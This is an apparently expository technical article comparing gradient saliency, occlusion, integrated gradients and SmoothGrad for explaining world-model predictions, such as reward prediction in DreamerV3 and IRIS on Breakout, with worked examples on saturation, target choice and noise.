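# Saliency methods for world-model predictions: gradient, occlusion and integrated gradients compared

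## World models and saliency maps: what is being explained

A saliency map is an image that marks which parts of a neural network's input mattered to one of its outputs. Computer vision researchers developed these maps to show which pixels led an image classifier to its label. The same methods apply to a world model, a network that learns to predict an agent's future observations and rewards from past observations and actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces world models to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier pairs of inputs and actions. Agents now use world models to compare plans, or to practise inside the models' predictions instead of in the real environment.

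In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each broken brick earns points, and a counter at the top shows the total. A world model predicts the reward from the frames and the player's actions. In *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) showed this with a model named IRIS. Starting from a single real frame, IRIS generated a stretch of play, predicting a positive reward when a brick broke and the end of the episode when the paddle missed the ball.

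The predictions were right, but their accuracy doesn't show what they depended on. The reward prediction could depend on the ball, on the paddle (whose position is a clue to where the ball is), or on the score display, whose digits change whenever points arrive. In ordinary play all three would give much the same prediction, but they would fail under different conditions. A model that depends on the digits, for example, would go wrong if someone covered the score display. A saliency map is meant to show which parts of the image the prediction depends on. It gives each pixel or patch a number, called its attribution, for its share in the prediction.

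The nearest published case is *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang took a version of IRIS that compresses each 64×64 frame into 16 tokens on a 4×4 grid, replaced the tokens one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Replacing the token that covers the region of the score and bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. Zhang also shifted the model's internal activations along directions that encode the position of the ball or the paddle. The paddle shift changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball shift.

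That does not settle the Breakout question. The score and the bricks share a token, so the first experiment cannot separate their effects. An equal shift in activations may not correspond to an equal distance on the screen, which weakens the comparison between the paddle and the ball. And Zhang measured changes in the predicted tokens of the next frame, not in the predicted reward.

Few other studies apply saliency methods to world models. More evidence comes from related networks, such as control policies (which turn observations into actions), time-series networks and weather forecasters. Even for policies, the evidence is limited. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the use of saliency maps on agents that learn from reward as mainly exploratory, and identifies only two studies that had moved towards systematic, quantitative analysis.

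### Inside a latent dynamics model

A single frame of Breakout does not show which way the ball is moving, so a model that has to predict the next frame needs some memory of earlier ones. Latent dynamics models keep that memory in a latent state, a compact internal description from which they make all their predictions. The best-known design is the recurrent state-space model, which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap et al., 2019) introduced for an agent named PlaNet. The later Dreamer agents also use it, and the notation below follows the third of them, DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023).

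The observation at step $t$ is $x_t$ and the action is $a_t$. The latent state consists of a recurrent state $h_t$ and a latent code $z_t$. One step of the model runs as follows.

The encoder, a convolutional network when the input is an image, compresses the frame $x_t$. The recurrent state carries memory from step to step, and a fixed function updates it from the previous state, code and action:

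$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The model then draws the code $z_t$ from one of two distributions. The posterior takes account of the current frame, and the prior does without it:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \ \text{when observing}, \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t) \ \text{when imagining}$$

Finally, three small output networks, called heads, take $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input. One reconstructs the image, one predicts the reward, and one predicts whether the episode continues.

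In these equations, the current frame $x_t$ appears only in the posterior, so a pixel can affect a predicted reward only through the sampled code. The PlaNet paper explains that this is deliberate, because otherwise the network would have a deterministic shortcut from the input to the reconstruction. In DreamerV3 the code is also discrete, which complicates any method that relies on derivatives. A ball in frame 10 can affect the reward predicted at step 10 through $z_{10}$, and the reward predicted at step 14 through $h_{11}$ and the states that follow.

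According to Hafner and colleagues in the PlaNet paper, a purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors. A purely random model has trouble remembering anything over several steps. In their experiments, good planning needed both a deterministic part and a random part.

Researchers call running a world model on its own predictions "imagining". The prior supplies each new code without a new frame, and the resulting sequence is called a rollout. In one demonstration, DreamerV3 received 5 frames and the full sequence of actions, and predicted the next 45 frames. A saliency map for a reward late in that rollout can only assign scores to the 5 real frames, since the model received no others.

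In Breakout, the reward head might depend on different pixels when the model is observing than when it is imagining, even for the same broken brick. When the model is observing, the reward head at step $t$ uses a state that already includes $x_t$. If the training data store each reward with the frame that shows its result, the brick is already gone in $x_t$ and the score has gone up, so the model could predict the reward from the score digits without using the ball. In a rollout, the model doesn't have that frame.

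Training pulls the prior and the posterior together. One term in DreamerV3's training objective moves the prior towards the posterior, so that the model learns to predict its next code. A second term, with a tenth of the weight, makes the posterior itself easier to predict. The gap that remains at a given step is the surprise, which Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, include among the standard signals in their software for analysing world models. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

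$$\text{surprise}_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The sum runs over the possible values of a discrete code. As a toy example, suppose the code has two values, one for a ball that bounces left and one for a ball that bounces right. The prior gives each a probability of 50%, and after the frame arrives, the posterior gives 99% to left. The surprise is about 0.64 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If the prior had given left only 1%, the surprise would be about 4.5 nats. DreamerV3's training stops reducing the divergence once it falls below 1 nat, so differences between very small surprise values probably mean little.

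### Other families of world model

IRIS has no recurrent state. An autoencoder turns each frame into a short string of tokens from a learned vocabulary. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, then predicts the next frame's tokens one by one, along with the reward and the end of the episode. Its memory is the sequence of past tokens and actions in its input. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduces DIAMOND, a diffusion model that works on the image itself. It starts the next frame as noise and removes the noise over several passes, guided by recent frames and actions. A separate network predicts the reward. Explaining a reward prediction from DIAMOND therefore means explaining that network, and the frame generator affects the prediction only when a rollout feeds generated frames to the reward network.

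Joint-embedding predictors have no image decoder. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced one such model, I-JEPA. As *ACT-JEPA* (2025) describes it, one encoder processes part of an image, another encodes a missing part, and a predictor estimates the second encoder's output from the first's. The training objective compares these representations, not pixels. I-JEPA takes no actions and predicts no reward, so the Breakout question has no direct counterpart. An analyst has to construct a number from the predicted representation and explain that instead. I-JEPA also works on still images, so it is a world model only in a loose sense, though later models in the family do predict the results of actions.

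*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which combines several of these ideas. The model compresses frames into continuous representations, and a transformer produces each new frame's representation by removing noise in four passes. The transformer also contains extra "agent tokens" for predicting rewards. These draw on the frames and actions, but nothing else in the network draws on the tokens, so the reward prediction at one step cannot leak into the predicted frames.

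All of these approaches were still current in 2026, in unequal numbers. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, sorted 163 papers that built world models, from 2018 to June 2026:

| Family | Papers |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | 63 |
| Autoregressive (each piece predicted from the ones before) | 37 |
| Latent dynamics and latent action | 29 |
| Explicit 3D or 4D scenes | 25 |
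| Joint-embedding | 5 |
| Occupancy (which parts of space are filled) | 4 |

The survey concentrates on models that generate observations, so these figures probably underrepresent other kinds. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats models that predict only what planning needs as a separate family. One example is MuZero, which predicts reward, value and policy and never reconstructs a frame.

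The most prominent releases of late 2026 generate scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), released in September, is an "autoregressive diffusion transformer", a hybrid of the two largest families. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* produces worlds that a user can explore in real time, and NVIDIA (2026) released open Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation in November. Research on control still uses compact latent models. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) plans with a model that predicts the next observation's representation, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses DreamerV3 as a representative of its kind. Transformers are becoming more common in both areas. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) compared discrete with continuous outputs, and token-by-token with whole-frame generation, using four models that were all built around a transformer.

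*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues against treating a transformer's attention weights as a ready-made map of what the model uses. Attention weights describe one point in the computation, where each position may already have mixed in information from others. Saliency methods generally follow the whole path from the input to the output. The paper is about language models, but the same reasoning applies to transformer world models.

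### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define attribution for a network with input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and a single number $S(x)$ that the analyst picks from its output. An attribution method assigns each $x_i$ a value $R_i$ for its contribution to $S(x)$. In the Breakout case, the $x_i$ are the pixels of one or more frames, and the target $S(x)$ is the predicted reward.

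There are two quite different things such a value could measure. Sensitivity is how much the target would move if the input changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the target is owed to this input being what it is. Ancona and colleagues separate them with a model of two investments, which predicts total capital after ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar returns far more in the second investment. Suppose the investor put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The contributions are then \$105,000 and \$10,000, so the first investment ranks higher. Both rankings are correct, because sensitivity measures the effect of an extra dollar and contribution measures how much of the \$115,000 came from each investment.

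In a neural network, the sensitivity of a prediction to an input can differ completely from that input's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the sensitivity is zero, although the input produced the entire rise. A reward prediction that has reached its ceiling may behave the same way, so that dimming the ball a little changes nothing but removing it would eliminate the predicted reward. A prediction may also be highly sensitive to a black pixel just ahead of the ball, because a bright dot there would alter the predicted bounce, even though the pixel contributes nothing compared with a black screen.

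The \$10,000 is a contribution only relative to investing nothing, which is an obvious reference point for money. Images have no equally obvious reference point. A black patch looks like empty background in Breakout, but in another game it could look like a hole.

The vocabulary can confuse newcomers because papers use different terms for the same distinction. Ancona and colleagues speak of "local" and "global" attribution, while Bastings and Filippova call local attribution "sensitivity" and reserve "saliency" for global attribution. But the original saliency maps for image classifiers showed the size of the gradient, which is a sensitivity. A saliency map may now show either kind of attribution.

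Three methods recur in this literature:

- Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the target with respect to each pixel.
- Occlusion covers part of the input with a fill value, runs the model again and records how far the target moves.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the real input, and multiplies each pixel's average by its difference from the baseline.

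Gradient saliency measures sensitivity, while occlusion and integrated gradients measure contribution. None of them can represent everything the model computes. For example, breaking a brick takes both a ball and a brick, and a list with one number per pixel can't show that the effect depends on the two together. Ancona and colleagues proved a version of this. For the contribution methods they studied, including integrated gradients and one-pixel-at-a-time occlusion, the scores in every group of pixels add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly.

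### The model and the world

By itself, a saliency map describes only the model, not the world. If the map for a predicted Breakout reward highlights the score display, the model's prediction depends on those digits, which only record points already scored and have no effect on the game.

A saliency map does not show whether a world model is good. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) defines a good model as one whose learned encoder recovers all the information about the environment's state and whose rollouts, under the learned dynamics, follow the environment's real dynamics. A saliency map tests neither condition, so the ball could have a high attribution in a model that predicts the wrong angle for its path. A low attribution also does not show that something is unimportant in the environment. As Wang and colleagues point out in their safety survey, two histories can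 be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that an agent needs in order to choose a safe action.

The map can also be wrong about the model. A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, rather than what looks plausible to a person. Ancona and colleagues note that a method's errors are hard to tell from the model's own, and they warn that people who judge maps by eye favour the ones that match their expectations. Most people expect a Breakout model to depend on the ball, so if a map highlights the score display, they are likely to blame the method even when the map is accurate.

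## Choosing which prediction to explain

Gradient saliency, occlusion and integrated gradients each explain a single number, the target. A world model outputs images, probability distributions and sequences of both, so an analyst has to reduce that output to one number before running any of the methods. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, treats this choice as separate from how to remove part of the input and how to summarise the effects. Two analysts who choose different targets can get different maps from the same method and the same frames.

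A weather forecaster makes the steps easy to see. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, studied a network that predicts the weather over France an hour ahead. It works on a grid of 512 × 640 points with 21 channels, such as wind and rain, so one forecast contains almost 6.9 million numbers. They reduced it as follows:

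1. Pick an input channel on which to display the attributions. They used the east-west wind at a pressure of 250 hPa, roughly 10 km up.
2. Pick an output channel to explain, in this case rain at the surface.
3. Draw a box around a region, here Paris, and average the predicted rain inside it.
4. Compute the derivative of that average with respect to every value in the chosen input channel.

For longer forecasts the network runs repeatedly on its own output, and the derivative passes back through every step. The map shows where a slightly different wind would change the average rain predicted for the box around Paris. It can't show whether temperature mattered more than wind, because it scores only the wind. If a change in the wind moved rain from one side of the box to the other, the average would stay the same and the map would not show the change.

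Even "the predicted reward" can be more than one number. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a reproduction of Dreamer 4 whose reward head outputs eight distributions, one per step, each over 255 bins. An analyst has to pick a step and summarise its distribution, most naturally by the mean. The mean can stay the same when the distribution changes a lot. Suppose the head gives a 50% chance to no reward and 50% to a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.5. If changing a pixel moved all the probability to a reward of 0.5, the mean would still be 0.5, and the pixel would get no credit for the change.

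A vector prediction also has to be reduced to a single number. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) explained policies that output one logit per action, a raw score that the network later converts into a probability. They blurred part of the image and took half the squared distance between the old and new logits. This suits occlusion, which compares two runs, but the derivative of this distance is zero at the original image, so gradient methods need a different number. *STAR* (2026), which applies gradients to a robot policy, averages the predicted actions into one vector and measures it along its own direction, holding that direction constant. The map then shows which pixels increase the predicted movement in that direction. The same reduction would work for I-JEPA, whose prediction is also a vector.

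### What each target measures

| Target | What the map shows in Breakout |
|---|---|
| Predicted reward | Which pixels affect the points predicted for one step |
| Value | Which pixels affect the total future reward predicted for the agent's way of playing |
| Mean of a predicted image region | Which pixels affect the brightness of one part of a predicted frame |
| Log-probability of one code or token | Which pixels make one particular code or token more or less likely |
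| Surprise | Which pixels made the new frame unexpected |
| Prediction error | Which pixels brought the prediction closer to the real next frame, or took it further away |

Value comes from a separate head, the critic. According to Challagundla and colleagues, DreamerV3 has a critic but PlaNet does not. A value map can look very different from a reward map because it includes things that will lead to reward much later. The closest evidence comes from the Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues, which were policies with a critic, not world models. In Breakout, the trained agent's policy map marked the ball and the paddle, while its value map marked the upper left of the wall, where the agent was digging a tunnel that would let the ball bounce behind the bricks. In one game, the far left of the wall stayed prominent in the value map for about 70 frames.

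A predicted image region is easy to interpret, but explaining it does not explain the predicted reward. A map for the predicted brightness around the ball shows the information the model uses to draw the ball, which the reward head may not use. The ball also covers only a few pixels, so it has little effect on the average brightness of a large box.

The log-probability of a code or token is closer to what the model predicts, but a code has no fixed meaning, so the analyst has to find out what it represents. In IRIS, the probability of a token also depends on the tokens already generated for the same frame, so the analyst has to keep those tokens the same in every run. The analyst also has to choose between probability, log-probability and log-odds. If a token has probability $p$ and its logit rises slightly while the other logits stay fixed, the probability rises at a rate of $p(1-p)$, the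 log-probability at a rate of $1-p$, and the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, at a rate of 1. At $p = 0.99$ the first two rates are about 0.01, so a map of either can look almost blank when the model is most certain. Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from logits than from probabilities.

Surprise compares the posterior with the prior, so it depends both on pixels in the current frame, which may show something unexpected, and on pixels in earlier frames, which may have set up the expectation. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, found that DreamerV3's surprise grew as they added noise to its sensors in driving and robot simulators. To find faulty sensors, they left out different sensors and kept the combination with the lowest surprise. This is much like occlusion, but with whole sensors instead of patches. A missing sensor is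 itself unexpected and raises surprise, so they trained the model with sensors missing at random. An occlusion map of surprise has the same problem. A rise in surprise when a patch is hidden may only be a reaction to the hole, but a fall probably means the patch held something unexpected.

Explaining the prediction error, $f(x) - y$, produces the same map as explaining the prediction, $f(x)$. Idé and Abe (2023) proved this for integrated gradients in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*: the real value $y$ is a constant, so it disappears from the derivative. It also cancels in occlusion, which subtracts one run from another. For example, if the model predicts a reward of 0.2 and the real reward is 1, the error is $-0.8$, but the map would look the same if the real reward had been 0.2 and the error zero.

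A squared error depends on $y$, but for a single number it adds little to gradient saliency. Its derivative is $2(f(x) - y)$ times the derivative of the prediction, which here multiplies every pixel's score by −1.6 and leaves their ranking by absolute value unchanged. It adds more for a whole predicted image, because it gives the most weight to the parts the model got most wrong. Challagundla and colleagues used a target of this kind for I-JEPA, scoring each visible patch by its contribution to the error in the predicted representation. When the target is an error, a positive attribution means the patch made the prediction worse.

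### Settings to fix and report

For a given target, the meaning of the saliency map depends on the actions, the random draws, the use of later observations and the horizon.

If a policy chooses the actions during a rollout, changing a frame can also change the actions, and the map then mixes the model's behaviour with the policy's. The software of Challagundla and colleagues draws actions from the agent's policy during imagination if there is one, so explaining the model alone requires a fixed action sequence instead. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) computes maps for a planner with a recurrent latent state. It keeps both the stored state and the selected action fixed, and labels its maps as conditional on both. Readers need that label because earlier frames can't receive any credit when the stored state is fixed.

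The random draws have to match between runs. In the earlier toy example, where the ball bounces left or right with equal probability, two runs on the same untouched frame would disagree half the time if each made its own draw. A comparison between an original and an edited frame would include the same chance differences. According to *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026), two runs of a diffusion model need to share the starting noise and any noise added in later passes, while two runs of a token model need to share the random number that selects each token. In a small grid world, the paper compares two rollouts that differ only in the actions from some step onward. The parts of the image that the change should not have affected stayed almost identical when the rollouts shared noise, but differed by chance when they used separate noise.

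Ma and colleagues tie each piece of noise to its time step. Giving both runs the same random seed can fail to match their noise, because one extra draw in either run shifts every random number after it. Even with matched noise, the map describes only one sampled future. Explaining the average prediction requires repeating the comparison over several noise samples.

Later real frames can also change the saliency map. Suppose an analyst hides the ball in frame 10 to explain the reward predicted at step 14. If the model then receives the real frames 11 to 13, the ball reappears and frame 10 gets little credit. If the model receives no real frames after frame 10, that frame may be the last input that shows the ball, so it may get more credit. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) calls a rollout fully open loop when no real future observation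 enters it. Each map should state whether its rollout was open loop.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled all four settings in *RolloutFaith*, a study of edits to world models' internal activations. Such edits differ from saliency but need the same care. Each model received some real frames (4 for DIAMOND, 64 for DreamerV3 and 8 for STORM, a transformer world model). It then made four predictions on its own, one with the edit, and eight more on its own. The edited and unedited runs used the same actions and noise. In one example from the platform game CoinRun, editing STORM immediately raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% in the edited run and 61.3% in the unedited run. The edit's effect had shrunk from 24 percentage points to 9, so either figure would have been hard to interpret without its horizon.

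A caption for the Breakout case might be "predicted reward at step 14; real frames 6 to 10; open loop from step 11; recorded actions; average of 20 shared noise sequences".

### Attributions over time, space and actions

A saliency map for an image classifier covers one image, but attributions for a world model cover every real frame the model received, so they form an array over time and space. Five frames of 64 × 64 pixels with three colour channels give 61,440 attributions for one target. Explaining each of 45 predicted rewards takes 45 such arrays. Summing the attributions across frames gives a simpler picture, but it hides when the information arrived, and positive and negative scores can cancel.

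Looking at only the latest frame can also mislead. Greydanus and colleagues altered only the current frame, although their agents had recurrent memory. In Pong, as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle but hardly marked the ball. They attributed this to the ball's predictable motion, which requires little attention to each new frame. The ball may still have strongly influenced the agent through earlier frames, which the map left out. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) avoids this problem in its maps of a Dreamer-type agent's policy by using only the first frame of each episode, when the agent has nothing to remember. These maps therefore can't show how memory affects the policy.

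Actions are also inputs, so a saliency method can assign them attribution that would otherwise go to pixels. A Breakout player moves the paddle left because the ball is heading left, so a recorded action is a clue to the ball's position. This clue is especially useful in an open-loop rollout, because the player chose the later actions after seeing frames that the model never received.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1 and hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, so a hug chosen in advance is worth 0.25 on average. But the agent in the training data could see the bear before choosing. If it hugged 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, a model that receives only the actions would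 learn that a hug is worth 0.85. In that data, a hug is evidence that the bear is a teddy, so an attribution method would correctly attribute the model's prediction to the hug.

Rezende and colleagues identify the problem in models that don't generate intermediate observations, such as MuZero. A model that generates these observations and conditions on them is less prone to the problem, as long as the observations contain all the information the policy used to choose its actions.

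The reverse can also happen. *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that if a policy nearly always takes the same action in a given situation, a model trained on its data can predict the outcome from the situation without using the action. The saliency method then credits the pixels with something that the action caused in the real environment. Reporting action attributions next to pixel attributions makes both cases easier to spot.

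### A two-frame example

A very small model is enough to compare the three methods by hand. It receives two frames, and each holds a single number, which could be the brightness of the ball: $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$. Its memory keeps half of the older frame and all of the newer one, and its predicted reward cannot exceed 1:

$$m = 0.5\,x_1 + x_2, \qquad r = \min(1, m)$$

Here $m = 1.5$, which is above the ceiling, so the predicted reward $r$ is 1. The model takes no actions and makes no random draws. Both frames are real and the model predicts the reward directly from the second, so the horizon is zero. The target is $r$. Explaining $m$ instead would be like explaining a logit instead of a probability, since $m$ still varies where $r$ is constant.

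## Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency scores each pixel by how fast the target changes when that pixel changes. If $y$ is the target and $x_i$ is the value of one pixel in one frame, the attribution is the absolute value of the derivative:

$$A_i = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced these maps for convolutional image classifiers. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but near a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

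$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + w^\top (x - x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The weights $w$ of this approximation are the gradient. Where the gradient is large, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest, with a network trained only on image labels. The boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which suggests that the gradient locates objects, but only roughly.

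For a world model, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model forward on the real frames and the chosen actions, up to the target.
2. Run one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the target through the head, the latent state and the encoder to the pixels.
3. Combine the colour channels, so that each pixel has one attribution.

In a recurrent state-space model, the derivative of the reward predicted at step $t$ passes through the latent code and the encoder's output $e_t$:

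$$\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial e_t}\,\frac{\partial e_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The middle factor is a problem in DreamerV3 because sampling a discrete code has no useful derivative, so the model uses the straight-through gradient instead. Earlier frames affect the reward through the recurrent state, and the same backward pass covers them. One pass therefore gives the attributions for every pixel of every frame, but each new target needs its own pass.

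The choice made in the third step can change the map. Suppose the derivatives for a pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, which is 0.3. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), which mapped an agent's value predictions, used the root of the summed squares, which is about 0.44. A plain sum gives 0.1, the effect of brightening all three channels equally. The sum suits questions about brightness, but it hides a strong response to colour.

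The closest published work to using gradient saliency on a reward head is *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which applied it to networks that predict the reward for a move from the image before it, the action and the image after it. In one case the gradient was large mainly for the later image. A Breakout model would give the same pattern whether it depended on the changed score display or on the missing brick.

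### Gradient times input

The gradient measures sensitivity, so it can be large for a pixel that contributes nothing. A common variant multiplies it by the pixel's value:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model, such as the one for the two investments, the estimate is exact and gives each input's contribution.

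In Breakout, multiplying the gradient by the input removes the black pixel just ahead of the ball from the map, since its value is zero. This is right if the analyst wants contributions relative to a black screen. But *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that the map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised it correctly. The result also depends on the range of pixel values. If they run from −0.5 to 0.5, mid-grey pixels disappear instead of black ones.

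Multiplying the gradient by the image often makes the map look sharper, because the image's edges show up in the map. Smilkov and colleagues warn that these edges can appear even when the gradient doesn't contain them.

The estimate can also be badly wrong for a model that isn't linear. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) identifies constants inside the network, called bias terms, as one cause. For example, a model might predict no reward until a pixel's brightness passes 0.9, with $r = \max(0, x - 0.9)$. At $x = 1$ the predicted reward is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so multiplying the gradient by $x$ gives the pixel a credit of 1, ten times the predicted reward.

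### Saturation

In the two-frame example, the memory $m = 0.5\,x_1 + x_2$ is 1.5, above the reward's ceiling of 1. A slightly brighter or darker ball in either frame leaves $m$ above 1, so the reward stays the same:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_1} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_2} = 0$$

Gradient times input is also zero for both frames, even though the two frames completely determine the prediction. If both were 0, the predicted reward would be 0. If both were 0.6, $m$ would be 0.9, below the ceiling, and the gradients would be 0.5 and 1.

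This failure is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats it as a violation of a basic requirement: if an input differs from a baseline in only one feature, and the predictions differ, that feature should receive a non-zero attribution. The gradient can violate this requirement because it depends only on the function's behavior at the input.

An analyst can sometimes avoid saturation by taking the gradient of a quantity computed before the saturating step, such as $m$. If a reward head outputs a distribution over bins, its mean saturates in the same way as a token's probability, responding less as the head becomes more certain. Other things being equal, the map for a brick that the model gives a 99% chance of breaking is about 25 times fainter than the map for a brick with even odds. Most software rescales each map to its own maximum, which hides this difference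 and can make noise look important. Reporting the largest raw gradient next to each map would show how faint it was before rescaling.

Saturation inside the network is harder to avoid. Recurrent networks often pass signals through sigmoid or tanh functions, which flatten at both ends. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* suggests that a method that doesn't rely on the local gradient could be especially useful for recurrent networks. DreamerV3 computes its recurrent state with such a network, so an old frame can have a tiny gradient even though the state still depends on it.

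### Noisy gradients

Raw gradient maps tend to be noisy, with isolated bright pixels all over the image. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) tested them on agents trained to play the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. These agents were control policies, not world models. They found that the noise often mixed with the important features, and judged the plain gradient very poorly suited to debugging.

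The researchers got better results with guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It helped them find two programming errors in an agent that was already scoring over 3,000 points. The part of the network that estimates value had strong but chaotic gradients and had learned nothing, which the score alone would not have revealed. It is disputed whether guided backpropagation describes the model at all, because randomisation tests on image classifiers suggested that it partly reconstructs the input.

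Smilkov and colleagues offered an explanation for the speckle. They moved in small steps from an image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The classifier gave the correct label throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially. A map made from a single image may therefore show patterns that would change if the image were altered imperceptibly.

This is partly because of how these networks are built. A rectifier is a unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of rectifiers is made of many linear pieces, each with its own gradient, and the gradient jumps wherever an input crosses from one piece to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values in small networks with one input, one output and 200 rectifiers per layer.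 Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

Balduzzi and colleagues also proved that, for two typical inputs, the correlation between gradients falls to $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers, or about 0.001 after ten. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline. With suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so it is still about 0.1 after 100 layers.

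These results are for untrained networks with random weights, and the authors expect shattering to lessen during training, so they don't show how badly the gradients of a trained world model shatter. An analyst can check this by adding different imperceptible noise to several copies of a frame and comparing the resulting maps. If the maps disagree while the prediction stays the same, a single map is weak evidence of what the prediction depends on.

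It is still unclear whether the speckle reflects features of the trained model or a limitation of the method (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025).

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x+\varepsilon_k}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

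*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples. On 200 randomly chosen images, SmoothGrad consistently gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient. The maps were judged by eye because no correct map existed for comparison. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applied SmoothGrad to game-playing agents with 20 samples and a noise level of 0.1.

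According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), with enough samples the average gradient equals the gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at each input is the average of the original model's outputs nearby. This holds only if the analyst averages the signed gradients rather than their absolute values. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +1 in half the samples and −1 in the other half. The signed average is 0, which is the blurred model's gradient, but the average of the absolute values is 1, which is not the gradient of any smoothed model. A caption should state whether the analyst averaged signed or absolute values.

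Since SmoothGrad explains the blurred model, more noise makes the map cleaner but less relevant to the original model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general trade-off and measures the gap between the original network and its smoothed version. In *AdaptGrad*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually set the noise level by hand or by rule of thumb, so some samples contain values outside the valid range, which adds noise to the map. This would matter in Breakout, where most of the screen is black and half of all noise values would push a black pixel below zero. Noise can also move the highlighted areas, as Essafouri and colleagues found for weather-forecasting models.

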